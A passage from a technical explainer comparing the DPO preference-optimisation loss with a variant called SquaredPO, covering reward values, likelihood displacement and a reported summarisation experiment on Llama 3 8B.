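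| Change in log probability | DPO reward | SquaredPO reward |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| +1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| −3 | −0.30 | −6.0 |
| −5 | −0.50 | −74 |

If the chosen response's log probability does not change and the rejected response's falls by 3, the margin is 6 and the loss is close to zero. DPO would need a relative shift of 60 for the same margin. SquaredPO can therefore satisfy the preferences with very small changes, and it heavily penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability. But the reward for raising the chosen response's probability peaks at a gain of 1 and then declines, so nearly all of a large margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability.

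Smaller changes in likelihood also correct fewer inverted pairs. If 70% of raters prefer the chosen response, perfect preference calibration requires a margin of 0.85. DPO reaches that margin by narrowing a gap of 20 to 11.5. With SquaredPO at the same beta, the rejected response needs to fall by only 1.6 if the chosen one doesn't change, which leaves a gap of 18.4. A loss can therefore resist displacement while barely changing the order of likelihoods.

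Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs with each loss, using a small set of added weights. They tracked how the log probability of every chosen summary in the training data changed, and had GPT-4 judge summaries for held-out posts. They report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and was more robust to over-optimisation than DPO, and describe its performance as competitive. That is a modest gain for a loss designed to remove displacement, but summarisation is a less demanding test than maths problems would be, because a post has many acceptable summaries.
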